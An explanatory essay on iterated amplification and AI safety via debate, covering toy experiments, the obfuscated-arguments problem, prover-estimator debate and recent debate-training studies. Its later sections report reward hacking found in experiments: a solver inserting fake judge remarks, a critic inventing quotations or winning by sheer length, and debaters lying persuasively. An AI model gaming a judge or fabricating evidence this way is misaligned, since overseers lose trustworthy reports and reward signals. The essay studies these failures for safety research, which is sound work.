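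H still has to decide what an hour is worth. At £15 an hour, the time saved is worth £45 million and the trams are better. At £10, it is worth £30 million and the buses are better. X never receives a reward for a good answer. Christiano and colleagues explain that the goal is implicit in how H combines the parts, and they hope X will learn H's value judgments along with the facts. H's judgment therefore determines whose result counts.

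X can answer the cost question the same way, with H splitting it into construction, maintenance and disruption. If every question has three parts and nothing goes wrong, the first trained version of X imitates one person. The second imitates a person with three such assistants, or four people in all, the third imitates 13 people, and the tenth imitates 29,524. X doesn't have to reason in the same steps as this imaginary team, because it learns only the answers. The teamwork doesn't have to be efficient either, because X has something to learn as long as H with several copies of X does a little better than one copy alone.

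### The toy experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five small computing problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network. They used a short program in place of H.

In one of the problems, X receives a rule for shuffling 64 items and must output a given item's position after up to 63 shuffles. To follow an item through 13 shuffles, the program first queries X for the item's position after 6. It then queries X for the position after another 6, starting from the first answer. Finally, it looks up where one more shuffle would move the item. The lookup is always correct.

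X learned all five problems almost as quickly as a model that trained on the correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of examples, whereas amplification consulted the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times. This was enough because a second network learned to break up questions as the program did and then did most of that work in its place. Amplification took somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, which would be worthwhile if H were an expensive expert.

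OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) contrasts AlphaGo Zero's method, which "reinforces an existing training signal", with amplification, which builds one from scratch. The conditions in these experiments were unusually favourable, because the program had a correct way to break up every question and every chain of questions ended in a reliable lookup. The transport question has neither. Christiano and colleagues say their results don't show whether people can break up real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy way people would do it.

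Errors also build up. An answer that depends on three parts, each correct 98% of the time, is correct only about 94% of the time if the errors are independent. In the shuffling problem, accuracy was slightly lower for questions that needed more levels of splitting.

### Somebody always wins at Go

In the discussion under Christiano's post, one reader objected that tree search works because "eventually someone actually wins the game", which keeps the network's predictions tied to reality. Even two hopeless players who finish a game of Go produce a correct result, whereas a person who consults several copies of a confused model may produce nothing of value. The reader later acknowledged misunderstanding part of the proposal, but this objection doesn't depend on the misunderstanding.

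Christiano agreed, writing that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than amplification and more likely to be stable. He added that this difference had partly motivated experiments on amplification.

Another reader suggested that amplification is grounded too, because the chain of questions eventually reaches a person with no model to consult. Someone replied that this is true when collecting training data. But while H is consulting X, there is no equivalent to the end of a simulated game, which provides information even if both sides move at random.

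In the transport example, if X puts the extra cost of trams at half its true level and H has no way to check, the mistake goes into H's answer, and the next version of X learns it. Asking more copies of X won't help, because they will probably agree with each other. In Go, by contrast, a network that overrates a position will lose games from it, and training will lower the estimate.

*A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (AlexMennen, 2018) describes a Go program that combines arbitrary position values with a strong search. The program would be very good at reaching the positions it rated highly, but it would still lose. AlphaGo Zero avoids this because its search also reveals which values are wrong. Retraining loses a little accuracy because the network only approximates the search, but the next search makes up for the loss. AlexMennen concludes that amplification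 could tolerate similar losses in training, provided H's involvement repairs them in the next round. This standard is more realistic than perfect training, but H can repair only the errors H can notice.

### Doubts about the training step

Other readers of Christiano's post worried more about the step in which X learns to imitate H's answers. A network can match H on the training questions and still behave dangerously on others. One reader considered this the hardest part of the approach. A reply recommended techniques for improving the network's worst-case behaviour, including training on inputs chosen to make it fail, formal verification, and tools for seeing inside the network.

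The reader thought these techniques could help with safety but doubted that the result would be competitive. A developer who uses only models that people have reason to trust has fewer to choose from than one who will use any model that works. The reader gave a 5% chance that building a generally capable AI system safely by this method would take OpenAI at most twice as long as building one as fast as possible, a 30% chance that it would take at most ten times as long, and a 60% chance that it would take at most a hundred times as long.

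Christiano was more hopeful. In 2017 he had put the chance at "perhaps as high as 50%" that the basic strategy could eventually train harmless versions of the best reinforcement learning agents. Neither estimate rests on an experiment. A third participant pointed out that early research might not settle the matter either, because little progress on a safe method could mean that safe and competitive AI is too hard, that the method is wrong, or that the work began too early. The doubter still thought amplification might be the most promising approach available, but expected that governments would also have to act.

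### Two copies and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) instead proposes a contest between two copies of a model. Both see a question, and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them said "the most useful true thing". One wins and the other loses, so this is again a two-player zero-sum game, and self-play can train both sides. A value function for debate would predict the judge's verdict from the transcript so far. Nash learning also has a judge choose between two answers, but debaters can point out what is wrong with each other's answers.

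Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. If both debaters play well, they go straight to the point that decides the question, and the judge has to assess only that point instead of hearing every argument for and against each place. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she should lose, because Bob has already shown that Alaska was not the best answer.

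AlphaZero can be seen as a debater with the rules of Go as its judge. A beginner can't tell whether a move is good, but can watch two strong players continue from it and count the score at the end. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) makes the same comparison but notes that few problems come as two-player zero-sum games.

Unlike the rules of Go, though, a judge can be persuaded to choose the wrong winner. Training rewards a debater for winning, so it will make the debater honest only if honest debaters win. Irving and colleagues explicitly assume that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

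Irving and colleagues also keep the game strictly zero-sum. Rewarding both debaters when both are honest would require defining honesty in advance, which nobody can do, and two debaters with a shared reward could agree on a consistent set of lies. But if only wins and losses count, a losing debater, like a Go player who is behind, has reason to gamble, perhaps on a misleading argument. The researchers suggest that the judge could instead give a score between −1 and +1, so that a debater has no reason to take a gamble that lowers its expected score.

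### How a weak judge could settle a hard question

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they require. In one example, Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Bob can ask her to split her count between the two halves of the range, choose the half whose count he thinks is wrong, and repeat the process on that half.

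| Range | Alice's count | How she splits it | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0–15** | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| **8–15** | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| **12–15** | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| **14–15** | 1 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

The judge checks that Alice's numbers add up, and then checks whether 15 is prime. It isn't, so Alice loses. Because each total has to match its parts, a false total means that the total for at least one half is also false, and Bob can choose that half. With a trillion numbers instead of 16, the debate would take about 40 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number.

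Irving and colleagues compare this with simpler kinds of training. A judge who answers questions alone can handle the class P, meaning problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). A judge who checks a single proposed answer can handle NP. If Alice makes one statement x and Bob one reply y, Alice can win honestly when

there is an x such that, for every y, the judge accepts x.

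Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This class includes finding the best move in Go when the number of turns is limited. But the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge follows a procedure that never goes wrong. Irving and colleagues call the argument an analogy and say experiments are needed to find out whether people can judge well enough.

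The debate paper's own experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a neural network, saw only four or six pixels of each picture. An honest debater and a liar each named a digit, then took turns choosing which pixels the judge saw. A picture counted as a success only if the honest debater beat all nine possible lies.

| | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change digit | Debate, liar must commit |
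|---|---|---|---|
| **4 pixels** | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| **6 pixels** | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment made most of the difference, because a liar who is allowed to change the story can adapt it to whatever the other side reveals. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent any, so lying was harder than it would be in words. Tree search chose the pixels, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn to debate honestly. Random pixels are also a weak baseline. Later studies compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser who may be right or wrong tries to persuade the judge.

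### Arguments too tangled to refute

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half of Alice's count was wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain what happens when he doesn't know. Let x be the product of two enormous primes, and suppose Alice claims that x is prime. A quick test shows both debaters that she is wrong. But she divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false. To find out which, Bob would have to factor x, which no known method can do in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. If he guesses, he has a one in ten chance of being right, and Alice then divides the range he chose into ten more. His chance of guessing right three rounds in a row is one in a thousand.

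This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, which Barnes described in 2020 after it arose unplanned in debate experiments. It contradicts the assumption that lies are harder to tell than to refute, because Alice lied with almost no effort and Bob can't refute the lie even though he knows it is one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that Bob gives a probability for Alice's original answer and for each of her supporting claims, and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. If she is right, she gains the size of his error, and otherwise she loses it. The game remains zero-sum, and human judgment settles the last claim.

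In the factoring example, Bob can say that x is almost certainly not prime and that each of the ten claims has a 90% chance of being true. These numbers are consistent, because he thinks that exactly one claim is false. Alice can't tell which one either. If she picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

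Alice earns nothing for her tangled argument. She also earns nothing for her original claim that x is prime, because the reward for that claim depends on how probable Bob considers it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, with not much more computation than Alice uses, Bob can always find probabilities that she can't reliably improve on.

Under the new rules, Bob can make an honest Alice's sound argument look weak by assigning slightly low probabilities to many true claims. The guarantee for honest debaters therefore covers only stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Suppose Alice concludes that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn her conclusion,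 so ρ = 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being wrong. A proof with 100 necessary steps has ρ = 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could add up to complete doubt about the result.

If Alice is honest but can find only unstable arguments, she will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as erring on the side of safety, since the judge could not distinguish her argument from a dishonest one. But the method would then reject some correct answers, including those that depend on long chains of reasoning in which every step matters.

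Training is also likely to be difficult, judging by the numbers in the theorem. With d levels of splitting after the first, the honest player's guaranteed average payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1). For ρ = 4 and d = 5, it is 1/4,096, while the payoff from the final round alone can be as high as 1. The limit on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each level, and this factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the main theorem after publication because the original definition of stability was wrong.

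In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models under these rules on questions about long texts. The players exploited weaknesses in the probability estimates or settled into uninformative play, and the method consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. Guan and Hou conclude that ordinary training can fail to find an equilibrium that rewards honesty. They may be right, but their players started from a model with one billion parameters, and the model in Bob's role sometimes failed to give a valid probability before training. They also trained Bob to make accurate estimates instead of giving him the opposite of Alice's reward. The result is a reason for caution about putting the theory into practice, but it doesn't show whether larger models would fail too.

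### When winning and truth come apart

Experiments with simpler debates have had more success. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges were right 4 percentage points more often after the debaters had trained to win. The most informative test so far is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), in which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on maths problems with a smaller, fixed model as the judge. One copy, Alice, solves the problem, and another, Bob, criticises the solution. The judge then votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. If six votes are in her favour, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

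The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| **Judge sees only the solution** | 72.6% |
| **Judge also sees Bob's criticism** | 74.7% |
| **Correct answers** | 77.3% |

The gain of two percentage points is small, and what happened after the peak matters more. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to add fake remarks from the judge or Bob, and by 60% of the way through training they appeared in almost every solution. With Bob, her accuracy stayed close to its peak. This stability is valuable on tasks without known answers, where a developer wouldn't know when to stop training.

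So winning matched being right fairly well for Alice, but less well for Bob. He was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but he earned more when the judge rejected them, and late in training he rarely conceded. In early trials without a word limit, he won almost every time by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. Their 150-word limit prevented this, but it also left Bob less room to explain a subtle mistake. With a weaker judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting her reply brought her accuracy nearly back to its level with the stronger judge.

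Another test by Kenton and colleagues bears on the assumption about lies. They used the correct answers to reward Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side was right. He learned this slowly, but became good at recognising wrong solutions when trained only to do that. Evidently, it was easier for him to know the truth than to convince this judge of it.

A critic may not need to learn at all, according to the first debate results from the research group Arcadia Alignment, published in 2026. Instead of training a model, the group generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 criticisms of each solution, then selected the ones that did best with the judge. On coding problems, selecting solutions this way raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, but choosing the most effective criticisms instead of ordinary ones made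 no measurable difference.

Kenton and colleagues came to the opposite view after finding, in preliminary runs, that a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. The amount of training may explain the disagreement. Over a full training run, a solver has time to discover what a fixed critic overlooks, whereas Arcadia Alignment mostly selected the best of ten samples. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic might help only under more optimisation pressure. Its main results also come from only 28 problems.

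Debate doesn't help every judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles without training them. In three pairs, a critic made the judge clearly better than consultancy did, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was hardly better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions are easy to test before training. Most of the benefit came from the first criticism, and further replies added nothing measurable.

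All of these tasks had answers the researchers could check, and most of the judges were models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a mistaken general belief about the subject.

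Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, who argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, there was no real change in accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. A weighted vote among several human judges did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. The results for AI judges were mixed. With no attempt to give the judges a prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

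Carro and colleagues see the improvement in the human results as support for debate. But after the debate, 42% of people still chose the false statement, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Training a model on those verdicts would often reward it for winning with a lie.
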